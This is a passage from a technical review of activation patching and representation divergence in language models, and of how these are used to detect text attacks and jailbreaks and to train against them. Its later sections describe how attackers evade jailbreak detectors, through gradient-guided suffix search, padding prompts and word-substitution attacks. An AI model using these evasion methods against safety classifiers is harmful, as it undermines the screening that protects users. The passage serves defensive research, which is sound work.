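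*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) measured this shift. Garg and Beck trained a 10-layer transformer without feed-forward networks on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers and patched one position at a time. At the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the correct answer's score about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. A few layers later, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect came from the final position. The same order appeared in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although the layer at which clean positions began to matter more depended on the task. Garg and Beck patched these models only under edits that kept the tokens aligned.

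*Lost in Reordering* (2026) instead chooses tokens by category. It patches each category layer by layer in Hindi and Malayalam questions with reordered words, and suggests that failures arise partly from how the model relates entities within and across sentences.

Hu and colleagues patched only the last token of multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-32B. Copying in its clean state after layer 54 of 64 corrected 80.7% of 187 wrong answers, and moving the state halfway towards the clean one corrected 51.3%. To check that the direction mattered, they made changes of the same length in other directions on 72 of the failures. The halfway patch corrected 51.4% of these, compared with 2.8% for random changes and 1.6% for random changes at right angles to the patch. The last token's state at layer 54 therefore strongly influences the answer, but the damage could have started in any earlier layer.

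Labiosa and colleagues' mathematics questions require a written solution, which gives another reason why a patch's effect depends on its layer. Each token that the model writes attends to the question in every layer. In a 32-layer model, if a patch covers the whole question after layer 2, new tokens attend to perturbed states only in the first two layers, compared with the first 30 if the patch comes after layer 30. Early patches therefore have an advantage regardless of what caused the failure.

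### Three maps of the same layers

In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 and fell to the baseline at layer 18. In Llama-3-8B, it worked best at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline through layer 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, early layers had no clear advantage over middle ones. Recovery averaged 73.1% in the first third of the layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last, and the best single layer was layer 23 of 48, at 82.1%.

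Recovery in Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 22 to 69 of 84 questions, which Labiosa and colleagues describe as questions the model answered correctly on clean text. If the 84 include questions the model also answered correctly with typos, low recovery from late patches means that the patches broke right answers. A baseline above zero suggests that the 84 do include such questions, because an unpatched model would get none right if it had failed them all, but the baseline could also be the random patch.

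Labiosa and colleagues compare this map with two others. One shows the divergence (LRD) at each layer, and the other shows how much accuracy on noisy questions changes when they train a small adapter in the five layers around each point. The table gives the rank correlations between the maps.

| Model | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapters | Patching and adapters | Passes the 80% control |
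|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 | No |

In both models that pass the control, patching restores the most answers where divergence is low. Labiosa and colleagues argue that divergence and patching must measure different things, because two noisy measurements of the same thing would correlate positively.

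That conclusion is sound within its limits, but neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on only three to five independent data points. With five points, even a perfectly reversed order has a 1 in 120 probability of arising by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-values below 0.001.

One would also expect a negative correlation in Llama-3 without any special relation between divergence and failure, because its divergence rises with depth while patches on long written answers become less effective. Phi-3.5 is more puzzling, because its divergence is high in the early layers, where patching also works best. A rank correlation gives every layer equal weight, so a correlation of −0.88 is possible if the early spike covers only a layer or two and divergence then gradually rises again.

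### Training adapters at different depths

The adapters use LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and adds to selected matrices the product of two thin trainable ones, here with an inner dimension of four. Labiosa and colleagues placed them on the attention matrices of a few layers at a time and trained them to make the model answer noisy questions as if the text were clean. They trained three adapters for each position and tested them on 500 questions with six kinds of noise. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the model without an adapter.

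| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | Not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the models worse at the task they were meant to improve. Adapters in the middle layers did the most harm, and the deepest layers were the only ones where all three models avoided a loss. The gains there were tiny, and when Labiosa and colleagues trained a new set of adapters, Qwen's 0.3-point gain became a 0.3-point loss. The new set also included the Llama-3 window missing from the first set, where the model lost 12.2 points.

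They left two other models out of the comparison. Mistral lost accuracy at every depth, but one adapter retrained with a lower learning rate gained 0.13 points, so the training settings probably caused the loss. In Gemma-2-9B, no adapter changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call cascade disruption, in which an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, even on clean text the model already handled well. To test this, they ran the original and adapted models on the same clean questions. The hidden states were identical before the adapted layers and differed in every layer after them. Total disruption was largest for the earliest adapters, and adapters that caused more disruption tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.43 to −0.66 across six positions per model.

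The explanation doesn't fit the middle layers well. If total disruption determined the damage, adapters in layers 0 to 4 would do the most harm, yet they did less than adapters a few layers later. The total would also be larger for an early adapter even if each layer changed by the same amount, because more layers come after it.

The training itself may have caused some of the damage. Adapting every layer lowered the three models' scores on clean questions by 8 to 14 points, about as much as on noisy ones. If the adapters learned to imitate the short solutions that come with the GSM8K dataset, they could have made the models reason less carefully on any text. This would also explain why the effect almost vanished on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. The only clear loss there was 1.8 points for Phi-3.5's layers 10 to 14. Labiosa and colleagues suggest instead that disruption builds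 up as a model writes a long answer. Training adapters on each model's own correct solutions could distinguish between the two explanations.

Their practical advice is to place adapters in the deepest layers by default and to avoid the layers that divergence or patching picks out. The table supports the first recommendation, but the second is too strong. In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence is highest in the deepest layers, where adapters did the least harm. In Phi-3.5, patching picked out layers 1 to 8, where adapters lost only about a point, while the worst window was layers 10 to 14. A separate method, based on weights and gradients, had predicted that Qwen's worst window would be its best. The sweep shows that patching is a poor guide to placing adapters, but not that the layers it picks out are always the worst.

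A gap between patching and repair is understandable, since a patch inserts the exact clean state for one question, while an adapter must learn one correction for every input. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found the same problem when editing facts in language models. Patching did not indicate which layer to edit, and the paper concluded that where a model carries a fact and where one can best change it are different questions. The mismatch is not universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right, and the correlation between the patching map and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

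### A gain that came from cut-off answers

A flawed test first led Labiosa and colleagues to think they had found a repair that worked. They added a term to the adapter's training that penalized differences between the adapted and original models' hidden states. In layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, this adapter appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. But the test stopped every answer after 100 tokens. Many solutions were longer, and the test counted a solution as wrong if it was cut off before its final number.

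Such a limit favors any change that shortens answers. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions but runs over the limit on 30 of those, so it scores 50. An adapted model solves only 76 but runs over on 15 of them, so it scores 61. The adapter seems to add 11 points, although the model now solves 4 fewer questions.

With a limit of 512 tokens, the same Phi-3.5 adapter lost 3.5 points instead of gaining 7.3. An adapter in layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the extra term, went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. Labiosa and colleagues also found that, under the longer limit, adding the extra term lowered Phi-3.5's score by 1.2 to 3.9 points. They recommend that tests of interventions on written reasoning include a comparison matched for answer length.

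### Why results for Qwen and Mistral differ

*Fragile Reasoning* also uses patching on GSM8K, and its results for three similar models look much more extreme. The researchers took the first 60 questions for each model whose answers flipped when names or number formats were changed. Patching restored the right answer to 43 of the 60 questions in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

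| | Labiosa and colleagues | *Fragile Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Random noise, such as typos | New names or number formats |
| Tokens patched | No restriction stated | Only those that differ between the texts |
| Controls | All-layer patch and random noise | None reported |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% with all layers patched | 72% with one layer patched |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65% with all layers patched | 5% with one layer patched |
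| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% with all layers patched | 0% with one layer patched |

Both papers find Llama-3 the easiest of the three models to patch, but they interpret low recovery differently. Labiosa and colleagues regard low recovery in a model as a sign that the procedure doesn't work properly on it. *Fragile Reasoning* attributes it to the failures themselves, which it sorts into three types. Failures are localized if patching restores more than half of them. If patching restores fewer than a tenth, they are distributed when removing attention outputs restores more answers than removing feed-forward outputs, and entangled when the reverse is true. The paper classifies Llama-3's failures as localized, Mistral's as distributed and Qwen's as entangled.

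A result of zero more likely comes from matching tokens incorrectly between the two runs. In the earliest layers, the runs differ mainly at the edited tokens, so a correct patch there makes the perturbed run almost identical to the clean one. This should restore most of the right answers, however widely the damage would otherwise spread in later layers. But changing "$5" to "5 dollars" moves the number to a different position, and a new name may have more tokens than the old one, so a patch could copy one word's state onto another.

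The published averages imply that about 15 of Qwen's 60 flips, 18 of Mistral's and 23 of Llama-3's came from new names, so most involved number formats. An all-layer patch would have exposed a mismatch. Qwen2.5-14B's ceiling of 85.0% is also evidence against the idea that failures in the Qwen family are generally hard to repair by patching, though that model is larger and the edits were different.

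Patching only the edited tokens has another limitation. Garg and Beck found that corrupted positions lose their influence within a few layers, so the design of *Fragile Reasoning* can find early damage but would miss a failure that patching other tokens in later layers could repair.

To decide between the distributed and entangled types, the researchers set the output of either attention or the feed-forward network to zero, one layer at a time. They counted a failure as restored if doing this at any single layer brought back the right answer. In Mistral, zeroing attention restored 27 of 60 answers and zeroing the feed-forward network restored 21. In Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. These differences of five or six questions could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for two separate types is weak.

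Deleting part of Qwen's network restored 29 answers, which is also odd because inserting clean hidden states restored none. In Llama-3, removing attention restored the right answer in an average of 5.8 of the 32 layers. A failure located in one place should not be repairable by so many different deletions. Many of these wrong answers may have been easy to reverse, like those that random noise restored in Qwen2.5-14B.

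### Attempted repairs

*Fragile Reasoning* then tests whether the three types predict how well repairs work. One method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at a layer. The vector is the average difference between the original and perturbed states over 100 examples. Another method trains only a few selected layers.

| Model | Failures tested | Restored by steering | Restored by training selected layers |
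|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 222 | 12.2% | 11.3% (layers 3–5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 195 | 7.2% | 7.2% (layers 0, 2 and 5) |
| Mistral-7B | 305 | 5.2% | 4.9% (layers 12, 14 and 27) |

A third method, ROME, rewrites a feed-forward matrix directly. The researchers tried it on Qwen, where it produced mostly malformed answers and a net loss of two.

Llama-3 does best, as the theory predicts, but its lead over Qwen in steering is small enough to be chance. The rates also count only failures that became right answers, not right answers that became wrong. Some recoveries would probably occur after any disturbance, since even the rounding differences Du and colleagues studied often changed whether a final answer was correct. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the 5% to 12% is real repair.

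Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest why one fixed vector helps so little. They corrected the attention output of layer 54 in Qwen3-32B, using the difference between each question's own clean and perturbed runs, and repaired 16 of 37 failures. Differences taken from other questions with the same answer letter succeeded in only 10 of 148 attempts, and random directions never succeeded. The right correction also depended on the order of the answer options. They presented each rewritten question with its options in four orders, and 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one order. Each successful correction required a new clean run for that order, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

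### Patching single attention heads

Chan and colleagues used patching on a finer scale. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, after substituting random tokens or shuffling part of the text at a rate of 30%. They chose these two edits because both keep the number of tokens unchanged. For each head, they measured recovery as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100\%$$

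where $O$ is either the negative log-likelihood or the change in the generated text. For example, if the negative log-likelihood is 3.9 on clean text and 8.6 on perturbed text, a patch that lowers it to 8.1 has a recovery of about 11%.

Chan and colleagues compared recovery with four scores that describe what an attention head does. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before, and duplicate heads attend to an earlier copy of the current text. Induction heads attend to whatever followed that earlier copy. Copying heads raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. To score copying, they passed 5,000 token embeddings through each head's value and output matrices and the model's output matrix, then counted how often the five highest-scoring predictions included the original token.

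The table shows how each score correlates with the change in how widely a head spreads its attention and with the recovery in negative log-likelihood from patching that head.

| Score | Attention change, random tokens | Recovery, random tokens | Attention change, shuffling | Recovery, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.47 | 0.15 | −0.67 | −0.01 |
| Duplicate | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
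| Induction | 0.57 | −0.15 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Copying | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Induction heads tended to spread their attention more widely after an edit, but patching them helped no more than patching other heads. Patching copying heads brought the largest recovery, even though their attention changed less consistently. As with layers, the heads that responded most visibly to an edit were not the ones where restoring the clean state helped most.

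A copying head could plausibly do harm in a passage full of random tokens because it makes the model predict those tokens again, whereas its output on the clean text promotes the original words. However, Chan and colleagues warn that the correlation doesn't show that copying is the cause. Some heads may strongly affect the output whatever their function, so patching them would always have a large effect.

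They tested part of this alternative by comparing heads while accounting for layer and the size of the value and output matrices. The correlation for copying remained 0.73 with random tokens and 0.51 with shuffling. But the size of these matrices doesn't measure how directly a head affects the model's predictions, and a head needs a fairly direct effect to get a high copying score. A stricter comparison would match copying heads with heads that affect the predictions just as directly but promote tokens other than the ones they attend to.

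## Using divergence to detect attacks and to train against them

Every measure of divergence so far has compared an edited text with its original. A company that runs a spam filter or a chatbot sees only the submitted text. To use divergence as a defence, the company has to create a second version for comparison.

### Masking words in the suspect text

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity* (GPS; Tuck and Verma, 2025) creates that second version by hiding words. GPS first ranks the words of the suspect text by how much they matter to the classifier. Its most successful version scores each word by the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding, using the model's own prediction as the label. GPS then replaces the 20 top-ranked words, one at a time, with the mask token that BERT-type models learn to fill in during training. It measures each word's sensitivity as the last-layer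 LRD between the suspect text and the version with that word masked. A small recurrent network takes the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as an attack or not.

In the paper's example, an attacker changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, twice the 0.014 from masking "awful" in the original sentence. The other words in the attacked sentence score 0.010 and 0.012.

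Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews (IMDb), business reviews (Yelp) and news stories (AG News), with classifiers built on RoBERTa and on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT from Microsoft. They attacked the texts with TextFooler, with BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from a BERT model, and with DeepWordBug, which misspells words. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, they made 5,000 training texts, half of them attacked, and 1,000 test texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets and classifiers. It includes two earlier detectors: TextShield, which combines several gradient-based word scores, and a method that measures how sharply the loss can rise around a text.

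| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, gradient ranking | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71 | 83 | 81 | 85 |
| TextFooler | 78 | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| DeepWordBug | 83 | 93 | 85 | 85 |

The 18 individual accuracy results range from 75.5% to 96.8%, although the paper's summary reports accuracy of over 85%. The five results below 85% are all for BERT-Attack, where the sharpness method is slightly better on average.

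As with the monitor for failures, most warnings would be false in ordinary use because attacks are rare. If 1% of texts are attacks and GPS misclassifies 11% of both attacked and clean texts, about one warning in 13 is correct.

### Why attacked texts are more sensitive

Averaged over all experiments, masking a word moved the representation of an attacked text about twice as far as that of a clean one. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the changed words, which they describe as artificial and unstable. But the ratio was nearly the same when GPS masked the words with the largest gradients (1.93) as when it masked random ones (1.88). In a short news story, 20 random words will include many of the changed ones, which may account for some of the similarity. Still, the result suggests that the whole text has become more sensitive, not only the words the attacker changed.

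A small margin could cause this. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text just past the boundary between two labels. Most clean texts are probably further away. If the last layer responds most strongly near that boundary, as the work on activation plateaus would suggest, masking almost any word will move an attacked text further than a clean one. GPS would then need more than 20 runs of the model to measure something that the classifier's confidence shows in one. Tuck and Verma did not include confidence among their baselines. An attack that kept replacing words until the classifier gave the wrong label high confidence would test this explanation, and it might also evade GPS.

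Tuck and Verma kept only attacked texts that had fooled the classifier. This is reasonable for a defender, because a failed attack does little harm. But it means that GPS was never required to distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. The detector could partly be recognizing odd word choices or misspellings, which both kinds share. The results therefore show that divergence can help to reveal a successful attack after the fact, but not whether it could have predicted which edits would succeed.

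### Unseen attacks and the words that changed

A detector trained on one attack usually worked on another. After training on TextFooler, GPS had an F1 score of 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. It also transferred to a new dataset (F1 scores of 0.855 and 0.878) and from one classifier to the other (0.827 and 0.880).

The exception was the transfer from misspellings to BERT-Attack's fluent replacements, where GPS's F1 fell to 0.649. That is below the 0.667 a detector would score by flagging every text, if half the test texts are attacks. The sharpness method scored 0.839 on the same transfer. F1 doesn't show whether GPS missed attacks or raised false alarms, but a company that had prepared only for typos would have had little protection against word swaps.

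Tuck and Verma also tested whether GPS detects attacks better when it finds the words the attacker changed. They scored each ranking method by how close to the top it placed those words, and compared this score with the accuracy of the detector that used the ranking. For BERT-Attack, the rank correlation over 24 combinations of dataset, classifier and ranking method was 0.65. It was 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug. By dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.90 on AG News to 0.26 on IMDb, where it could easily be due to chance.

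For word swaps, finding the changed words and detecting the attack tend to go together. But the correlation is across ranking methods and settings, not individual texts. Ranking words by gradient works better than ranking them by attention or at random on both tasks in most settings, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. So the correlation doesn't show that GPS detects attacks in the same texts where it finds the changed words.

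### Following a direction instead of a distance

Chatbots face a different kind of attack called a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Often a jailbreak isn't a small edit of a harmless prompt, so there is no original to measure its distance from. Several detectors instead use labelled prompts to learn where harmful prompts lie in the space of hidden states.

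Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, learn one direction per layer. They take the last token's hidden state for many harmful and harmless prompts and compute

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are the average states of each group, and $S_\ell$ describes how much prompts within a group differ from one another. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same kind already vary a lot. The cosine between a new prompt's hidden state and $v_\ell$ then gives one number for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these numbers started near zero for harmful prompts and rose steadily through the middle layers. For harmless prompts they stayed flat or went up and down.

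Their detector, HERALD, reduces the curve to seven numbers and passes them to a very small neural network. One is the share of layers at which the curve rises. This is nearly the same calculation as the Cascading Amplification Index, but along a learned direction. Two others are the curve's value at the last layer and the layer at which it first crosses a threshold.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested HERALD on eight sets of prompts, using the hidden states of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 score, out of 100, was between 84.7 and 89.3. The best of four guard models, which are separate language models trained to screen prompts, scored 87.8. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 98.4, and the best guard model scored 96.9. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beat every guard model on this set, whichever of the four models supplied the hidden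 states, but their results show this only for OLMo2-7B.

Most of HERALD's performance comes from the learned directions. With OLMo2-7B, the value at the last layer alone gave an average of 87.8, and the shape of the curve added 1.5 points. Replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered performance by 9.4 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the curve rises because the intent of a jailbreak becomes clear gradually. This explanation confuses position in the text with depth in the network, since the last token can attend to the entire prompt from the first layer on.

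In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues use small neural networks as probes instead of single directions. They train one probe on each layer's last-token state. They then pick five to eight layers whose probes work well and react differently to different kinds of rewording, and train another classifier on those layers' combined hidden states to form a detector called Sentinel.

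Sentinel averaged 90.5% to 93.7% accuracy across four benchmarks and six models, compared with 58.3% for Meta's guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, it reached 91.2%, while the best of three other methods that use the model's internals reached 71.8%.

On one of the four benchmarks, a set of labelled toxic and neutral texts, Sentinel did not do noticeably better with any of the six models than a detector that flags everything. With Qwen3-4B, it caught 99.96% of the toxic texts with a precision of 84.5%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 84.5% of the texts are toxic and that Sentinel also flagged practically all the neutral ones. The training data may explain this. The harmful examples were sexually explicit texts and the harmless ones were descriptions of cosy homes, so the classifier could have learned to flag anything that isn't about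 a cosy home.

Liu and colleagues also measured ordinary divergence. They reworded harmful prompts and averaged the cosine distance between the original and reworded last-token states over all layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.09 when a sentence presenting the prompt as harmless or fictional came before it, and 0.47 when a similar sentence came after it. They count the sentences placed before the prompt among the highly effective attacks and conclude that a detector based on a distance threshold would tend to miss the stealthiest attacks.

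That fits the view that divergence is a poor guide to success, but much of the gap probably comes from measuring at the last token. A sentence added at the end changes the words just before that token, while one added at the beginning leaves them unchanged. David and colleagues found that a typo's effect on the hidden states fades within about ten tokens, and the effect of an added sentence may fade similarly.

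### Attackers who know the detector

All these accuracies were measured on attacks designed without the detector in mind. Someone who knows how the detector works can search for a text that fools both it and the model, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

Tuck and Verma did not test GPS against an attacker who knows how it works. Mohammad and Bayazıt tried a weaker attack, adding up to 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD's F1 score fell from 86.3 to 81.5. A version that uses the highest value in any layer fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. Padding requires no knowledge of the detector's learned directions, and Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that an attacker who has them might be able to evade it.

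Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the chosen layers, the probes' weights and the detection threshold. The attacker uses a gradient-guided search descended from HotFlip to change a string at the end of the prompt until the detector's harm score drops below 0.5. Against a single-layer version of Sentinel, the search succeeded every time, after 13 steps on average. Against the full version, it succeeded in at most 58% of cases within 500 steps.

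Using several layers therefore makes evasion much harder. Liu and colleagues report that changes which lowered the score in early layers often raised it in later ones. But a detector that misses up to 58% of attacks falls far short of the accuracy of over 94% "under white-box adaptive prompting" that they claim in the paper's introduction. The 58% also comes from one search with a fixed number of steps, and a better search might get more attacks past the detector. On the other hand, their stated search objective has no term for the model's answer, so some of the prompts that got past Sentinel may no longer have worked as jailbreaks.

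In a further test, described as stricter, the attacker must also keep the hidden states close to those of the original prompt, which the model refused. The attack always failed under this condition, but the condition handicaps the attacker. To get an answer, the prompt has to move the model away from refusing, so no real attacker would agree to keep the hidden states close to those of a refused prompt. The failure shows that the two requirements conflict, but it doesn't show that Sentinel can withstand a stronger attacker.

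### Training clean and attacked texts to look alike

If attacks work by moving hidden states, a model trained to keep those states stable should be harder to fool. Researchers have tried this directly, by penalizing the distance between the hidden states of the original and altered text, and indirectly, by training the model to tolerate noise.

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, took the indirect route with a method called RSMI. It adds random noise to the outputs of hidden layers, both in training and in use, and averages the predictions of several noisy runs. Averaging over noise comes with a guarantee. In the basic version, which adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ only to the input, the averaged prediction cannot change as long as the input moves less than

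$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the average probabilities of the two likeliest labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is about $1.28\,\sigma$. Moon and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for noise in the hidden layers. As with the safe distance, replacing a whole word may well move the embeddings further than the guarantee allows.

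RSMI also masks the words with the largest gradients before it classifies a text, so that the model has to rely on the context. These are the same words that GPS would probe. If the noisy runs give different labels, RSMI tries more combinations of masks and takes a vote. Much like Tuck and Verma, Moon and colleagues assume that predictions for attacked texts are less stable than those for clean ones.

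The table shows their results for BERT on IMDb reviews. The last column gives the average accuracy under TextFooler and two other word-substitution attacks, PWWS and BAE.

| Training | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.6% | 11.3% |
| With attacked texts added | 92.6% | 40.2% |
| RSMI, noise only | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| RSMI, noise and masking | 92.2% | 65.1% |

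The gain is large, and accuracy on clean reviews does not fall. The attacks could query the defended model, but none was designed to deal with noise or masking.

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, penalize the distance itself. They generate attacked versions of the training texts and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the usual classification error on clean texts. The second term measures the distance between the final classifier's input vectors for the clean and attacked texts, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. With this loss, the reported robustness of BERT and RoBERTa was state of the art on three datasets. *DiffuseDef* (2024) instead trains an extra layer to remove noise from the encoder's output before classification, without constraining how far an attack can move that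 output.

Later attempts to stabilize models' internal computations have had mixed results. JaSMin's penalty on attention brought modest gains in image classifiers, while the stability term that Labiosa and colleagues added to their adapters lowered accuracy.

### Whether the smaller gap is what helps

If a defence lowers divergence and raises accuracy under attack, that does not by itself show that divergence causes failure, because the higher accuracy could be causing the lower divergence. The vectors just before the classifier largely reflect the label the model is about to give, so an attacked positive review that the model classifies as negative will lie among the negative reviews. Anything that corrects the prediction also moves the vector back among the positive ones. Formento and colleagues' plots show this. After their training, the model classified 118 more attacked texts correctly,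 and those texts now lie within the clusters of clean ones.

A defence can also change both quantities separately. RSMI's masks can remove the words an attacker inserted, which makes the attacked input more like the clean one before any layer processes it. Its noise makes the attacker's search less reliable, because the model's confidence varies from one query to the next. Attacks on BERT needed an average of 1,567 queries against RSMI and 681 against ordinary fine-tuning. Either effect could raise accuracy even if the layers enlarged a given difference as much as before.

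Formento and colleagues measure the distance between the set of clean texts and the set of attacked ones, not between each text and its own original, so that distance can shrink without attacked texts moving closer to their originals. Suppose clean positive reviews lie at +1 and clean negative ones at −1, in equal numbers, and every attack moves a review to the other point. The two sets then coincide, so the distance between them is zero, even though every attacked review is 2 away from its original and has the wrong label. A model can also reduce cosine distance without becoming more robust, by giving all texts the same large component, which the classifier can ignore.

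Formento and colleagues come closer to an experiment than Moon and colleagues, because they intervene on a distance. If two models differ only in whether $\lambda$ is zero, and the one with the penalty withstands more attacks, then the penalty caused the improvement. But besides shortening a distance, the penalty gives the model information about the attacked texts' labels, by grouping those texts with the clean ones. And perhaps only the part of the suppressed movement that affects the classifier's scores matters.

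One could separate these effects by training three models on the same attacked texts. The first would be penalized only for the part of each hidden-state difference that changes the scores, and the second only for the part that doesn't. The third would have no penalty but would learn the correct labels of the attacked texts. If overall divergence makes a model fragile, the second model should also become more robust. A fair comparison would test all three on the same edited texts as well as on fresh attacks, because an attack run separately on each model produces different edits.

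Such a test should include edits that change the right answer. Chen and colleagues' models became less responsive to antonyms when trained to ignore synonym swaps, and penalizing all divergence could have the same side effect.
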